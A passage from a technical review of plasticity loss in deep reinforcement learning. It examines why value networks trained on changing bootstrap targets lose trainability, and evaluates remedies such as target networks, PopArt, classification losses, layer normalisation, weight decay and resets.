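Although a value network has no class probabilities to flatten, a rise in the overall level of its targets should have a similar effect, because every prediction is then too low and the errors all have the same sign. This is an extrapolation, since Lyle and colleagues observed the erasing phase only in classification.

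If erasing predictions kills units, the damage should depend on how many the network has to erase at once. The experiment on random CIFAR-10 labels fits this. Each convolutional network trained for the equivalent of 40 rounds of 100,000 steps. At the extremes, replacing all the labels every 100,000 steps did severe harm, while replacing 1% of them about every 1,000 steps did almost none.

Replacing just 10% of the labels at a time caused a rapid decline. Networks with leaky ReLU units, which never go completely flat, declined slightly more smoothly but otherwise similarly, so dead units can't be the whole explanation. The total amount of change can't explain the difference between conditions, because it was the same in all of them. A likely reason is that when only 1% of the labels are new, the other 99% of the images still hold the hidden units in place.

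Bootstrap targets usually change slightly for many states at once, whereas the experiment replaced labels with completely new ones and varied how many it replaced. The results suggest that smooth target drift is fairly safe and that an agent is at greater risk when it discovers a large reward, but the experiment tested neither case.

### Sharper curvature and conflicting gradients

Networks can also lose plasticity while most of their units still work. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues asked whether gradient training itself moves a network towards weights that are hard to train, or whether any movement away from a carefully chosen initialisation does so. They started two copies of a network from the same weights, then trained one on changing targets and moved the other by a random step of the same length at every update.

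They then examined the loss for a new task, in which the network had to shift its current predictions by random amounts. One measure was the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most sharply, and gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ. With a learning rate of 1/λ, the error along a direction with a curvature of 1 takes about 7 steps to halve if λ = 10, and about 690 if λ = 1,000.

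The largest curvature rose in both networks, but the extreme values grew much faster in the trained one. The trained network also developed interference, in which the gradients for different inputs pointed in opposing directions, so an update that reduced the error on one input increased it on another. The random walk produced no interference.

This is good evidence that the direction of the steps matters as well as their number and length. But random steps largely cancel out, so after 10,000 of them a network is only about 100 step lengths from where it began. Steps that tend to point the same way can carry it much further, so some of the extra curvature may come from the distance travelled. The comparison also lacks a third network trained on fixed targets, which would show how much of the damage comes from the changing targets and how much from gradient training in general.

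### When the errors change direction

The empirical neural tangent kernel makes it possible to predict which new targets will be hard to learn. Write e for the list of errors on the training inputs and K for the kernel. One small step of gradient descent lowers half the squared error by about

η eᵀKe

For two inputs, suppose each gradient has a squared length of 1 and the dot product between them is 0.98. The result then depends on the signs of the errors:

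| Errors on the two inputs | Half the squared error | eᵀKe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 3.96 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.04 |

The errors are equally large, but the network corrects the first pair 99 times as fast, because almost any step moves both predictions together.

With fixed targets, a badly conditioned kernel like this one may do little harm. If most of the remaining error is in directions the network learns quickly, training goes well, and the error left in slow directions may be too small to matter. New targets can put a large error in a slow direction. Lyle and colleagues (2024) argue that a kernel that suited the old errors need not suit the new ones. A learner with changing targets therefore needs a kernel that works reasonably well in many directions.

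Damage to hidden units changes the kernel directly. In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU unit with output h and outgoing weight a contributes

h(x)h(x′) + a² x·x′

to the entry for inputs x and x′ if it is active on both, and nothing otherwise. A dead unit contributes nothing anywhere. A unit that is active on every input adds to every entry, which tends to make the network move its predictions together when the inputs are similar.

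Lyle and colleagues compared the kernels of several networks on batches of 64 inputs. A ReLU network that had memorised a series of random labels had many dead units, and its kernel had split into blocks. A leaky ReLU network had a milder version of the same problem. In both, the gradients for different inputs were more alike than in a newly initialised network, and their sizes varied more. Training on targets with a large offset produced a similar kernel through a different mechanism.

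These comparisons make it plausible that several kinds of damage all affect the kernel, but they come from a few example networks. Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the kernel matters. In their experiments, reducing churn helped to preserve the kernel's rank and improved learning.

Wu and colleagues argue that existing proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training error don't apply to a value network trained on changing targets. Those proofs require a well-conditioned kernel that stays stable during training. A sufficiently wide network with random weights has a full-rank kernel with probability 1, but a value network begins each round from the weights that fitted the previous targets. Its kernel could still keep full rank, so experiments are needed to show whether the rank falls.

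### Growing weights

When targets keep changing, the network keeps making new errors, and correcting them can make its weights larger. Lyle and colleagues trained several types of network for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images whose labels were repeatedly re-randomised, and in all of them the weights grew as they lost plasticity. How larger weights slow learning depends on whether the network has normalisation layers.

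Without normalisation, larger weights make the loss sharper. For example, a single active ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 3, an outgoing weight of 4 and an input of 1 has a kernel entry of 3² + 4² = 25, the square of the weight norm, so gradient descent is stable only for learning rates below 2/25, or 0.08. Doubling both weights raises the entry to 100 and lowers the limit to 0.02. A learning rate of 0.05, which was stable with the original weights, would then overshoot further with every step.

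Normalisation can make a network's output depend only on the direction of a weight vector, not its length. The gradient is then perpendicular to the vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem every step along it makes the vector longer. If the vector starts with a length of 1 and each step has a length of 0.01, its length is about 10 after a million steps. A step that turned the vector by 0.57 degrees at the start now turns it by only 0.057 degrees, so the network learns a tenth as fast even though the learning rate is unchanged. Plain gradient descent slows down even more, because the gradient itself shrinks as the vector grows.

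When a network can fit fixed targets exactly, its gradients fade and its weights stop growing. New targets restart the growth, so target drift can do harm even if no single change is large. Long training on noisy data would have the same effect.

The two kinds of network differed as this account predicts. In networks with normalisation, performance on new labels declined smoothly as the weight norm rose. In those without it, the norm rose quickly and then levelled off, because saturated units stopped passing on the gradients that would have made the weights grow further. The most damaged networks therefore don't necessarily have the largest weights. This helps explain why weight norm had no consistent correlation with plasticity across the 128 DQN agents, even though weight growth can cause plasticity loss.

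The weights in different layers can also grow at different rates. A learning rate that suits one layer is then too high or too low for another, and the total weight norm doesn't reveal the imbalance.

### Shrinking gradients from new data

The problems so far have come from gradients that are too large or point in conflicting directions. Wu and colleagues argue that when an agent has a replay buffer, the gradient from new data also becomes too small.

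Their analysis assumes that the network fits its buffer as well as it can in every round. Let Q be the predictions at the start of round k, yₖ₋₁ the old targets and yₖ the new ones. The buffer's distribution is μₖ, and dₖ is the distribution of the newest episode. The gradient at the start of the round is

(1/k) E_dₖ( 2(Q − yₖ₋₁)∇Q ) + E_μₖ( 2(yₖ₋₁ − yₖ)∇Q )

The first term comes from visitation shift and the second from target drift. The network has just minimised the loss on the old data at the old targets, so the gradient of that loss is 0. Only the newest episode, which makes up 1/k of the buffer, contributes to the first term.

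Wu and colleagues get a gradient that shrinks like 1/k by setting the drift term to 0. This is correct at the last step of an episode, but at earlier steps the drift term can be much larger than the term for new data. Suppose that in round 1,000 the newest data have an error of 1 and all the targets rise by 0.1. If ∇Q is similar everywhere, the drift term is about 100 times as large as the term for new data. The drift may also fade as the values at later steps settle, but the theorem gives no rate.

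The 1/k rate also requires a buffer that never discards data. In the experiments, the buffer held a million transitions and the Double DQN agents trained for ten million steps. The buffer was full after a tenth of the run, so the share of new data stopped falling at that point.

Even where the rate holds, a small gradient is not the same as plasticity loss, because a fresh network trained on the same buffer would also give the newest episode a weight of only 1/k. Adam offsets part of the effect, since it largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, but the signal from a few new transitions may still be hard to detect among noise from many old ones. This version of the argument is convincing, but it describes a slow response to new data more than a damaged network.

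The remedy, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent transitions more often. A transition's chance of selection is proportional to

max( w_min, 1 − age/T )

In the main SAC experiments, w_min was 0.1 and T was 80,000 steps. If one transition arrives per step and the buffer is full, the newest 7% of the transitions supply about 30% of each batch. The method can't remove a 1/k decay in an unlimited buffer, because old transitions keep their minimum weight and would eventually dominate again.

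Wu and colleagues tested it with TD3 on five simulated robots, Double DQN on three Atari games and SAC on four harder robot tasks, and report consistent gains. The most detailed results are for SAC on a humanoid running task:

| How the agent sampled its buffer | Return |
|---|---|
| Uniformly | 190 ± 8 |
| Linear decay with age | 229 ± 37 |
| Exponential decay | 187 ± 30 |
| Quadratic decay | 133 ± 11 |

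The gain from linear decay doesn't depend on careful tuning. Across 25 combinations of T and w_min, with five runs each, every average was between 202 and 242. The advantage ranged from 17% to 30% across three replay ratios and was largest at the highest ratio, five updates per step. Reversing the weighting to favour old data shrank the gradients and lowered the score below that of uniform sampling.

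The failure of the other two schedules seems to contradict the theory, since they were meant to favour recent data even more strongly. Wu and colleagues attribute it to overly aggressive weighting. For quadratic decay, another possible cause is the printed formula, which squares 1 − age/T. This term falls below −1 for transitions older than 2T, so their weights exceed 1 and keep rising with age. If the code follows the formula, the quadratic-decay agent trained mostly on its oldest data, and its low score is consistent with the reversed test.

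These results are good evidence that recent data should get extra weight on such tasks, but weaker evidence about plasticity. Wu and colleagues also prove that an agent's performance depends on its errors in the states that its current policy and the optimal policy visit. Sampling recent data reduces errors in the current policy's states, which would help even a network with perfect plasticity. They measured plasticity with GraMa, the gradient-based indicator, without probe tasks, and they treat a higher value as a good sign in one place and a bad sign in another. A fresh network trained on the same weighted batches would be a better control. If it improved just as much, restored plasticity would not explain the improvement.

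### Stuck in old optima?

The mechanisms above make learning slow or unstable. *Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) proposes instead that networks get stuck. On this account, weights that were optimal for an old task are at a poor local optimum for the new one, where the gradient is close to 0. The remaining weights have to make up for the trapped ones, partly by suppressing the outputs of their units, which then become dormant.

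Under this proposal, a slight change of task should leave weights trapped near their old optimum, while a large change should remove that optimum and produce gradients strong enough to revive dormant units. To test this, He trained PPO on a simulated running robot for 20 million steps, then trained PPO's value network on an unrelated regression problem, fitting a fixed formula with 17 inputs. At both learning rates tested, a network with many dormant units learned the formula about as well as a fresh network.

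The result is a useful warning against equating dormancy with plasticity loss, but it doesn't establish the proposal. The experiment didn't test a similar task, where the account predicts the most trouble, or provide independent evidence that the value network had lost plasticity. The agent with more dormant units had learned its original task faster than the comparison agent and reached a similar score. The formula is also mostly smooth, so a network might fit it well and still fail on the jagged targets that Lyle and colleagues use as probes.

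A theorem in the same paper links dormancy to zero gradients, but these are gradients with respect to a unit's inputs, not its weights. The theorem therefore means only that a unit whose output is always 0 doesn't respond to its inputs. It can't show that a lack of training signal made the unit dormant. The introduction also claims benefits from perturbing trapped weights and from gradient-free optimisation, but the main text reports neither experiment.

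Other evidence points against the prediction that smaller changes do more harm. Replacing all the CIFAR-10 labels at once was much more harmful than replacing 1% of them. Liu and Mou also attribute plasticity loss to poor local minima, but in their account small changes are safe because the weights can follow the minimum as it moves.

The probe results from the 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues are relevant to both versions, because a network stuck in a local optimum should level off at a high loss. Their convolutional network instead improved more slowly and erratically, which favours poor conditioning over trapping, at least in this network. But over 2,000 steps, a very slow descent can look like a plateau. A stronger test would start from the same saved weights, train on new tasks ranging from similar to unrelated, and continue long enough to see whether the loss stops falling.

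## Methods that slow, rescale or re-encode the targets

If changing targets damage a value network, altering how they change should reduce the damage. Target networks and multi-step returns affect when the targets change and how much they depend on the network's own predictions. Normalisation and classification losses leave the underlying values changing as before, but alter their scale or the form in which the network learns them. Many of these methods raise returns, but that alone is weak evidence about plasticity because each method also has other benefits.

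### Periodic copies and moving averages

As *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) recounts, periodic copying entered deep reinforcement learning with DQN, and slow averaging came with actor-critic methods. The averaged version updates the target network's weights after every step:

θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

If the main network's weights change suddenly just after a copy and then stay constant, the average reflects a fraction 1 − (1 − τ)ⁿ of the change after n updates.

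| Updates since the change | Copy every 1,000 updates | Moving average, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 139 | 0% | 50% |
| 919 | 0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

Periodic copying gives the network 1,000 updates of ordinary regression and then a jump. Averaging gives it a steady drift in which no step exceeds 0.5% of the change. (The targets follow these percentages only roughly, because the average is over weights and not predictions.)

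The experiments that replaced CIFAR-10 labels at different rates suggest that gradual changes in the targets are safer than sudden ones. Lyle and colleagues (2023) list target-network updates among the events that can make Adam's steps too large. They add that DQN agents often set Adam's ε much higher than the default, which suggests that practitioners had already adapted to the problem without identifying it. But none of this work compares copying weights into the target network with averaging them in the same agent. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) also treats the sudden change at each copy as a problem, and proposes merging old weights into the new target network according to how sensitive the Q-values are to them.

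How long should the targets stay fixed? Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat each interval between copies as one round of approximate value iteration. If the largest error before a round is E, and the fit misses that round's targets by η, the error afterwards is at most

γE + η

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, an error of 10 falls to 9.5 or less, but an error of 1 could rise to 1.4, so fits can be rough early on but need to be accurate in later rounds. For Q-learning with a table, Weissmann and colleagues prove that the interval between copies should grow by a factor of about γ^(−2/3) with each copy. With γ = 0.99, it doubles about every 103 copies. This schedule reduces the number of samples needed by a logarithmic factor compared with the best constant interval.

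They also ran experiments in a gridworld and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Agents with short intervals sometimes failed completely, those with medium intervals learned quickly and then stalled, and those with long intervals learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the interval during training helped agents that started with short intervals and did not harm those that started with long ones.

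The gridworld agent stored its values in a table, which can't lose plasticity, so the benefit there must have come from something else. Longer intervals average out more of the noise in rewards and next states, and Weissmann and colleagues attribute the failure of the shortest interval to overestimated values early in training. Higher returns with a target network are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that moving targets reduce plasticity.

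A learner that uses a target network still has to pass through intermediate value estimates to reach the final ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that the target network stabilises bootstrapped learning but doesn't change the final values.

### The cost of stale targets

Information about rewards can't move back through the states while the target network is fixed. In the 100-state version of the earlier chain, the first state's target becomes correct only after 99 copies. If the agent copies its weights every 2,000 updates, this takes 198,000 updates.

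A stale target can also push a prediction the wrong way. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tracked DQN's weights on four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. At about 98% of the points they checked between copies, the main network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was. This is expected because the main network becomes the next target network, but it means the next copy will probably reverse any update that conflicts with the main network's current estimate.

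Their method, TARL, draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half with the best agreement. Let δ be the temporal-difference error computed with the main network's own target, and δ̄ the error computed with the target network's. The score is 1 if the errors have the same sign and δ is at least as large in magnitude. Otherwise it is

|δ| / ( |δ| + |δ − δ̄| )

Suppose the current prediction is 5 and the main network's own target is 7, so δ = 2.

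| Target network's target | δ̄ | Score | Relation to the main network's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Same direction, smaller change |
| 9 | 4 | 0.5 | Same direction, but too far |
| 4 | −1 | 0.4 | Opposite direction |

The network still trains towards the target network's values. The method only postpones transitions with poor scores until the networks agree about them.

On ten Atari games, TARL raised Double DQN's best score by a median of 38%, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 4% to 99%. Training on a double-sized batch without selecting from it performed much like ordinary Double DQN. With SAC, whose target network is a moving average, TARL raised average performance over training by 10%. In MinAtar, copying weights to the target network a tenth as often lowered DQN's average performance by 23% but the TARL version's by only 2%.

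These results suggest that much of the harm from infrequent copying comes from fitting targets that the agent will soon reverse. The targets still jump at every copy, so TARL's success doesn't show that the jumps are harmful. Pleiss and colleagues measured returns, not plasticity. Training on the transitions with the worst agreement reduced performance by 72%, but selecting those with the largest errors reduced it by 74%, and selecting those with the smallest errors reduced it by 97%, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of agreement specifically.

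### Learning without a frozen copy

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) removed the target network. Its algorithm, PQN, also has no large replay buffer. PQN runs many copies of the environment in parallel, computes targets for the new data with the current network, trains on those data briefly and then discards them. It relies on layer normalisation in the network for stability.

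PQN outperformed PPO on ten Atari games. On the full set of 57, it needed more frames than Rainbow to reach the same median score, but trained about 50 times as fast. In the survival game Craftax, it scored 16.0% of the maximum, compared with PPO's 15.3%. Adding a buffer of a million transitions made training about six times slower and did not change the final performance.

So a value network can learn well without targets that stay fixed for thousands of updates. But PQN isn't a clean test of constantly moving targets, because it holds the targets for each batch of experience fixed while it trains on that batch. It also made only 780,000 gradient updates in the Atari comparison, while Double DQN made 12.5 million, so its network had less time to deteriorate.

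Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Performance-Gap Between Target-Free and Target-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed DQN's target network on 15 Atari games. Average performance over training fell by 60% without layer normalisation, but by only 10% with it. The harm from letting the targets move with every update therefore depends heavily on whether the network uses layer normalisation. This fits the idea that normalisation preserves plasticity, but it could equally mean that normalisation stops errors from feeding back into the targets and growing.

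They then tried a compromise that freezes only a copy of the last layer. The features feeding this copy still change with every update, so the targets still move, but less than they would with no frozen weights. In networks without layer normalisation, this reduced the performance gap from 60% to 18%.

The full method, iterated shared Q-learning, adds more output layers, or heads, to the same features. The first head is frozen, and each later head learns from targets computed with the head before it, so the last head can be several steps of value propagation ahead of the frozen one. At regular intervals, each head except the last copies the weights of the next. With layer normalisation and nine learning heads, the method performed 6% better than DQN with a full target network while using about half as many parameters. With 49 heads, performance declined slightly.

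Vincent and colleagues also measured how much each update changed the targets. The targets changed more with nine learning heads than with one, yet the features had a much higher effective rank and the agent performed better, so smaller target changes do not always mean better features or higher scores. The higher rank may be due to the extra heads, which make more predictions from the same features.

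### Longer returns

An n-step return replaces some of the prediction in a target with observed rewards:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

In the four-state chain, two-step targets become correct for every state on the second sweep instead of the fourth. With n-step targets, the prediction has a weight of γⁿ, so under a fixed policy and with exact fitting, the largest change in the targets shrinks by that factor in each round. Using more steps also makes the targets noisier. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the reward part of the target when γ = 0.99 and each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

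| Observed rewards | Weight on the prediction | Rounds for the drift to halve | Noise from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 69 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| All (Monte Carlo) | 0 | No drift | 7.1 |

Longer returns therefore reduce the target movement that bootstrapping causes, but they don't remove the movement that a better policy causes, because the agent earns different returns as it improves. The Monte Carlo return of a transition stored in a replay buffer is a fixed target, but it reflects the actions of an old policy, so it is out of date.

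PQN blends returns of different lengths. It computes them backwards from the end of a short stretch of play:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ( λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a) )

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary one-step target, and larger values rely more on observed rewards. With λ = 0.65, the targets in the blend use about three observed rewards on average if the stretch is long enough. In tests on ten Atari games, Gallici and colleagues found that 0.65 was the best value they tried and clearly better than 0.

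This could be due to less target drift or to the faster spread of reward information, which would help a tabular method just as much. The evidence on plasticity is mixed. Monte Carlo targets prevented the fall in effective rank in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but Nikishin and colleagues' Atari agent still benefited from resets with 20-step targets.

### Normalising the targets

In the Atari game Pong, rewards are −1 or 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. The original DQN clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, which made the games easier to learn with one set of hyperparameters but encouraged agents to collect many rewards instead of large ones. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed a method called PopArt that normalises the targets instead:

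ỹ = (y − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. The network learns to predict ỹ from its features h, and the agent converts the output back into a value:

Q = σ(w·h + b) + μ

Changing μ or σ would normally change every prediction, including the correct ones. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

w_new = (σ / σ_new) w

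b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Suppose μ = 10, σ = 2, w·h = 1 and b = 0.5. The prediction is 2 × 1.5 + 10 = 13. If μ rises to 16 and σ to 4, leaving w and b unchanged would raise the prediction to 22. The adjustment changes w·h to 0.5 and b to −1.25, which keeps the prediction at 4 × (−0.75) + 16 = 13.

If PopArt gives each new target a weight of β in its running estimates, and updates those estimates before the network trains on the target, the normalised target ỹ can't exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude. For β = 0.0001, this limit is about 100, however large the original target is. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) updates the estimates after the gradient step, so the limit doesn't apply to the first large target, but it reports that updating them first wasn't necessary.

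With plain gradient descent, normalising the targets also keeps updates to the hidden layers at a reasonable size. These updates are proportional to both the errors and the last layer's weights, each of which grows in proportion to the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the updates. Adam already removes much of this effect. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam seemed to neutralise many of the differences in scale for an agent with a single value output.

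Subtracting μ probably matters more for plasticity than dividing by σ, because the targets that impaired later learning were those with a large mean. In the image-naming environment with γ = 0.99, PopArt turns the optimal values of 99 and 100 into about −0.3 and 3 if the data cover all ten actions equally. The network no longer has to represent a large constant, and the difference between right and wrong actions becomes large relative to the targets.

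PopArt does not slow the drift, though. If the target in the example above is now 19, the prediction of 13 is 6 too low. The normalised error is 1.5, and the network still has to learn the correction, because van Hasselt and colleagues designed the method to leave predictions unchanged. If PopArt preserved plasticity, that would support the explanation based on target size more than the one based on target movement.

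### Turning values into classes

A value network can also learn its targets by classification. It divides the range of possible values into bins and uses a softmax to output a probability for each bin. Its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bin centres. Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ between the target probabilities p and the network's probabilities p̂.

A two-hot target splits the probability between the two nearest bin centres so that their weighted average equals the target value. HL-Gauss, a smoothed alternative, centres a normal distribution on the target and gives each bin the probability that falls within it. The table shows a target of 3.2 with bins of width 1 and a standard deviation of 0.75.

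| Bin centre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| HL-Gauss | 1% | 16% | 48% | 30% | 4% |

Both encodings have an average of 3.2. If the target rises to 4.2, 80% of the two-hot probability has to move to different bins, compared with 48% for HL-Gauss, so a small drift changes the HL-Gauss labels less. Both encodings also limit the gradient when the target jumps by a large amount. The gradient for each of the network's outputs before the softmax is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of the squared error grows with the distance to the target.

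*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared these losses in DQN agents on 60 Atari games. HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error, which did better than two-hot. Applying squared error to a softmax output gave no improvement, so limiting the range of predictions isn't enough. HL-Gauss also helped with larger networks and other tasks, including a simulated robot task where its peak performance was 67% higher.

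To imitate improving values, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with targets from the same kind of jagged random function as the plasticity probe, plus an offset. Every 5,000 steps, they drew a new function and raised the offset by 8, from 0 up to 32. The squared-error networks became slower to fit each new set of targets. Networks with either classification loss reached about the same error at every offset, and HL-Gauss did best. This is direct evidence that classification can preserve plasticity, but the function and the offset changed together. Since large offsets are harmful even when the targets stay fixed, the gain may come entirely from handling large targets better.

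Another test, in offline reinforcement learning, replaced Q-learning with SARSA, which computes its targets with the next action recorded in the data and so estimates the value of a fixed policy. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared with SARSA. Farebrother and colleagues take this as evidence that classification helps with non-stationarity. SARSA still bootstraps, so its targets also drift at first. If target movement explains the result, the movement that matters must come from the changing policy. But SARSA also removes Q-learning's maximum over next actions, which tends to select overestimated values, and HL-Gauss may instead be better at limiting the harm from overestimation.

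A result from the same paper makes it unlikely that moving targets alone explain HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error. The standard Atari setup randomly repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time. When Farebrother and colleagues turned this off, the two losses performed about equally well, even though the agents were still improving and their targets still moving. Resistance to noise must therefore account for a good part of the usual advantage. Classification also helps when targets never change. In earlier work cited by the paper, classification beat regression at predicting a chess engine's fixed evaluations.

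In 2024, Lyle and colleagues tested plasticity directly, using DQN agents in the image-naming environment. With γ = 0.99, agents trained with squared error lost plasticity even with layer normalisation. Two-hot targets appeared to eliminate this loss of plasticity. The values still had to rise towards 100, so the network could evidently track this increase without losing plasticity once it no longer needed large features to represent large numbers.

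With γ = 0, however, agents with two-hot targets lost plasticity. Without bootstrapping, each target is just the immediate reward, 0 or 1, which never changes for a given image and action. Lyle and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence. The network becomes almost certain of a particular bin, so the loss spikes when the task changes. For example, if the network gives the correct new bin a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy is 13.8, compared with almost 0 on the old task.

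Label smoothing fixed this by mixing each two-hot target with an equal probability for every bin, so the network never learns to rule any bin out. With 51 bins and 10% smoothing, each bin keeps a probability of at least 0.2%. If the network had fitted its smoothed targets exactly, this would limit the loss on a new two-hot target to about 6.2. HL-Gauss doesn't give the same guarantee, because it spreads probability only to nearby bins and leaves distant ones near zero.

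Re-encoding also has practical drawbacks. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found that two-hot targets greatly reduced plasticity loss but sometimes made the learned policy less stable. In their experiments, these targets also needed very different optimiser settings. The two-hot agents in *Stop Regressing* used a learning rate four times that of the squared-error agents, so comparisons between the losses also involve a change in optimiser settings.

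## Methods that keep the network trainable

An agent's designers can help the network keep fitting new targets without altering the targets themselves. Some methods limit the loss of plasticity by controlling the size of the weights or of the signals between layers. Others restore plasticity during training by replacing some or all of the weights.

### Layer normalisation and weight decay

Layer normalisation takes the weighted sums zᵢ of all the units in a layer for one input, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

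ẑᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) / σ

The activation function then acts on ẑᵢ, usually after a learned rescaling and shift. Suppose training has pushed the sums of a layer's three ReLU units down to −3.5, −2 and −0.5 for some input. Without normalisation, all three would output 0. Normalisation changes the sums to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the third unit is active. A unit can still be dead if its sum is below the layer's average for every input. But its sum affects the other units through μ and σ, so gradients still reach its incoming weights. Klein and colleagues report that normalisation can revive dead units this way.

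Weight decay limits weight growth by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. In the earlier example of a normalised network, steps of length 0.01 lengthened a weight vector from 1 to about 10 over a million steps. Shrinking the vector by 0.005% per step would keep its length at about 1.

Lyle and colleagues (2023) used probe tasks to compare several remedies on DQN agents in the image-naming environments. They tried four types of network, including a ResNet-18 and a small transformer. Layer normalisation and two-hot targets preserved the most plasticity. Methods that penalised or perturbed the weights tended to help less, and layer normalisation sometimes did better than resetting the last layer at every target-network update. Widening the network also helped, but a convolutional network large enough to fill a GPU's memory still lost some plasticity.

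Lyle and colleagues then added layer normalisation to Double DQN on 57 Atari games. It improved performance across the benchmark without retuning, often in games where the original network's gradients were badly conditioned. They caution that this doesn't show that reduced plasticity loss caused the improvement, since they ran the probe tasks only in the smaller environments.

In a 2024 study, Lyle and colleagues combined remedies for different kinds of damage, using layer normalisation to control the weighted sums and weight decay to control the weights. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 for 20 tasks of 75,000 steps each, with labels that changed between tasks. Accuracy tended to improve from task to task. Normalised networks with a gradient penalty, InFeR or a more elaborate optimiser did not consistently outperform this combination. Changing targets are therefore not enough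 on their own to cause plasticity loss, because a protected network can keep learning under the kind of change that damages an ordinary one.

The benefit of combining layer normalisation with weight decay did not carry over to Atari, where weight decay interfered with learning in Rainbow and C51, a version of DQN that learns values by classification. Layer normalisation alone gave both agents modest gains. It also improved SAC on almost all the simulated robot tasks, with especially large gains on humanoids.

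The interference may arise because weight decay also shrinks the predictions and bootstrapping compounds the error, a feedback that image classifiers don't have. In the earlier example with a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If each fit is 1% too low, the estimate Q settles at about 50, the solution of Q = 0.99(1 + 0.99Q).

Weight decay is not always harmful in reinforcement learning. Sokar and colleagues found that weight decay worked about as well as periodic resets for DQN on 17 Atari games with one update per environment step. But both methods lowered performance for SAC on two simulated robots.

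### Weights of fixed length

Layer normalisation doesn't stop weights from growing, and in normalised layers, each gradient step changes the direction of larger weights less. SimbaV2, a network design introduced in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025), rescales every weight vector to length 1 after each gradient step. A step of a given length then turns a vector by about the same angle throughout training, with no weight decay to tune.

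SimbaV2 also replaces layer normalisation with scaling each layer's feature vector to length 1. Scaling the observations directly would discard information, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). The network therefore first adds a constant coordinate. With a constant of 3, the inputs become (1, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 3), which remain different after scaling. Learned scaling factors let some features count more than others.

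Lee and colleagues tested SAC with this design on 57 simulated control tasks for a million environment steps each. The scores are normalised averages.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SimbaV2, one update per step | 0.848 |
| Simba, its predecessor, in its most compute-intensive version | 0.818 |
| BRO, which uses periodic resets | 0.807 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.749 |

SimbaV2 improved further with larger networks and more updates per step, without resets. The sizes of its weights, features and gradients stayed stable during training, while Simba's fluctuated widely.

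These scores show that an agent can make many updates without resets, but not how much of the gain comes from normalisation. SimbaV2 also learns values by classification and divides rewards by a running measure of the spread of returns, both of which help it handle large targets.

Fixing the length of the weights can also slow learning, as it did in the 2024 study by Lyle and colleagues, which rescaled each layer's weights to their initial norm. Klein and colleagues describe a possible explanation: in a normalised network, growing weights act like a gradually falling learning rate, and agents may need this decline to learn some behaviours. A network with fixed-length weights may need an explicit learning-rate schedule instead.

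### Full and partial resets

A hard reset replaces weights with new random ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues do this periodically and keep the replay buffer, so the agent can train the new weights on all its stored experience. For robots with simple sensor inputs, this usually means resetting the whole network. Atari agents usually keep their early image-processing layers, because plasticity loss seems to be concentrated in the later ones.

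A soft reset, also called shrink and perturb, blends old and new weights:

θ_new = αθ_old + (1 − α)ψ

where ψ is a fresh random initialisation. With α = 0.8, blending an old weight vector of length 10 with an unrelated new one of length 1 gives a vector of length about 8. The blend keeps most of the old vector's direction, so the network retains some of what it has learned. If α is too high, the reset restores little plasticity, and if it is too low, the network forgets too much. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari agent, SR-SPR, that combines soft resets of the early layers with hard resets of the later ones. It can make up to 16 updates per environment step.

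The main drawback of a hard reset is a sudden drop in performance, which could be dangerous for a real robot. *AltNet*, presented at a conference in May 2026, avoids the drop by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared replay buffer. At fixed intervals, the agent resets the acting network and swaps the two networks' roles, so a newly reset network trains before it acts.

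The table compares AltNet with ordinary SAC, standard resets and an ensemble method that resets one of several networks at a time. The scores are areas under the learning curve, averaged over four simulated robot tasks.

| Updates per step | SAC | Standard resets | Ensemble resets | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
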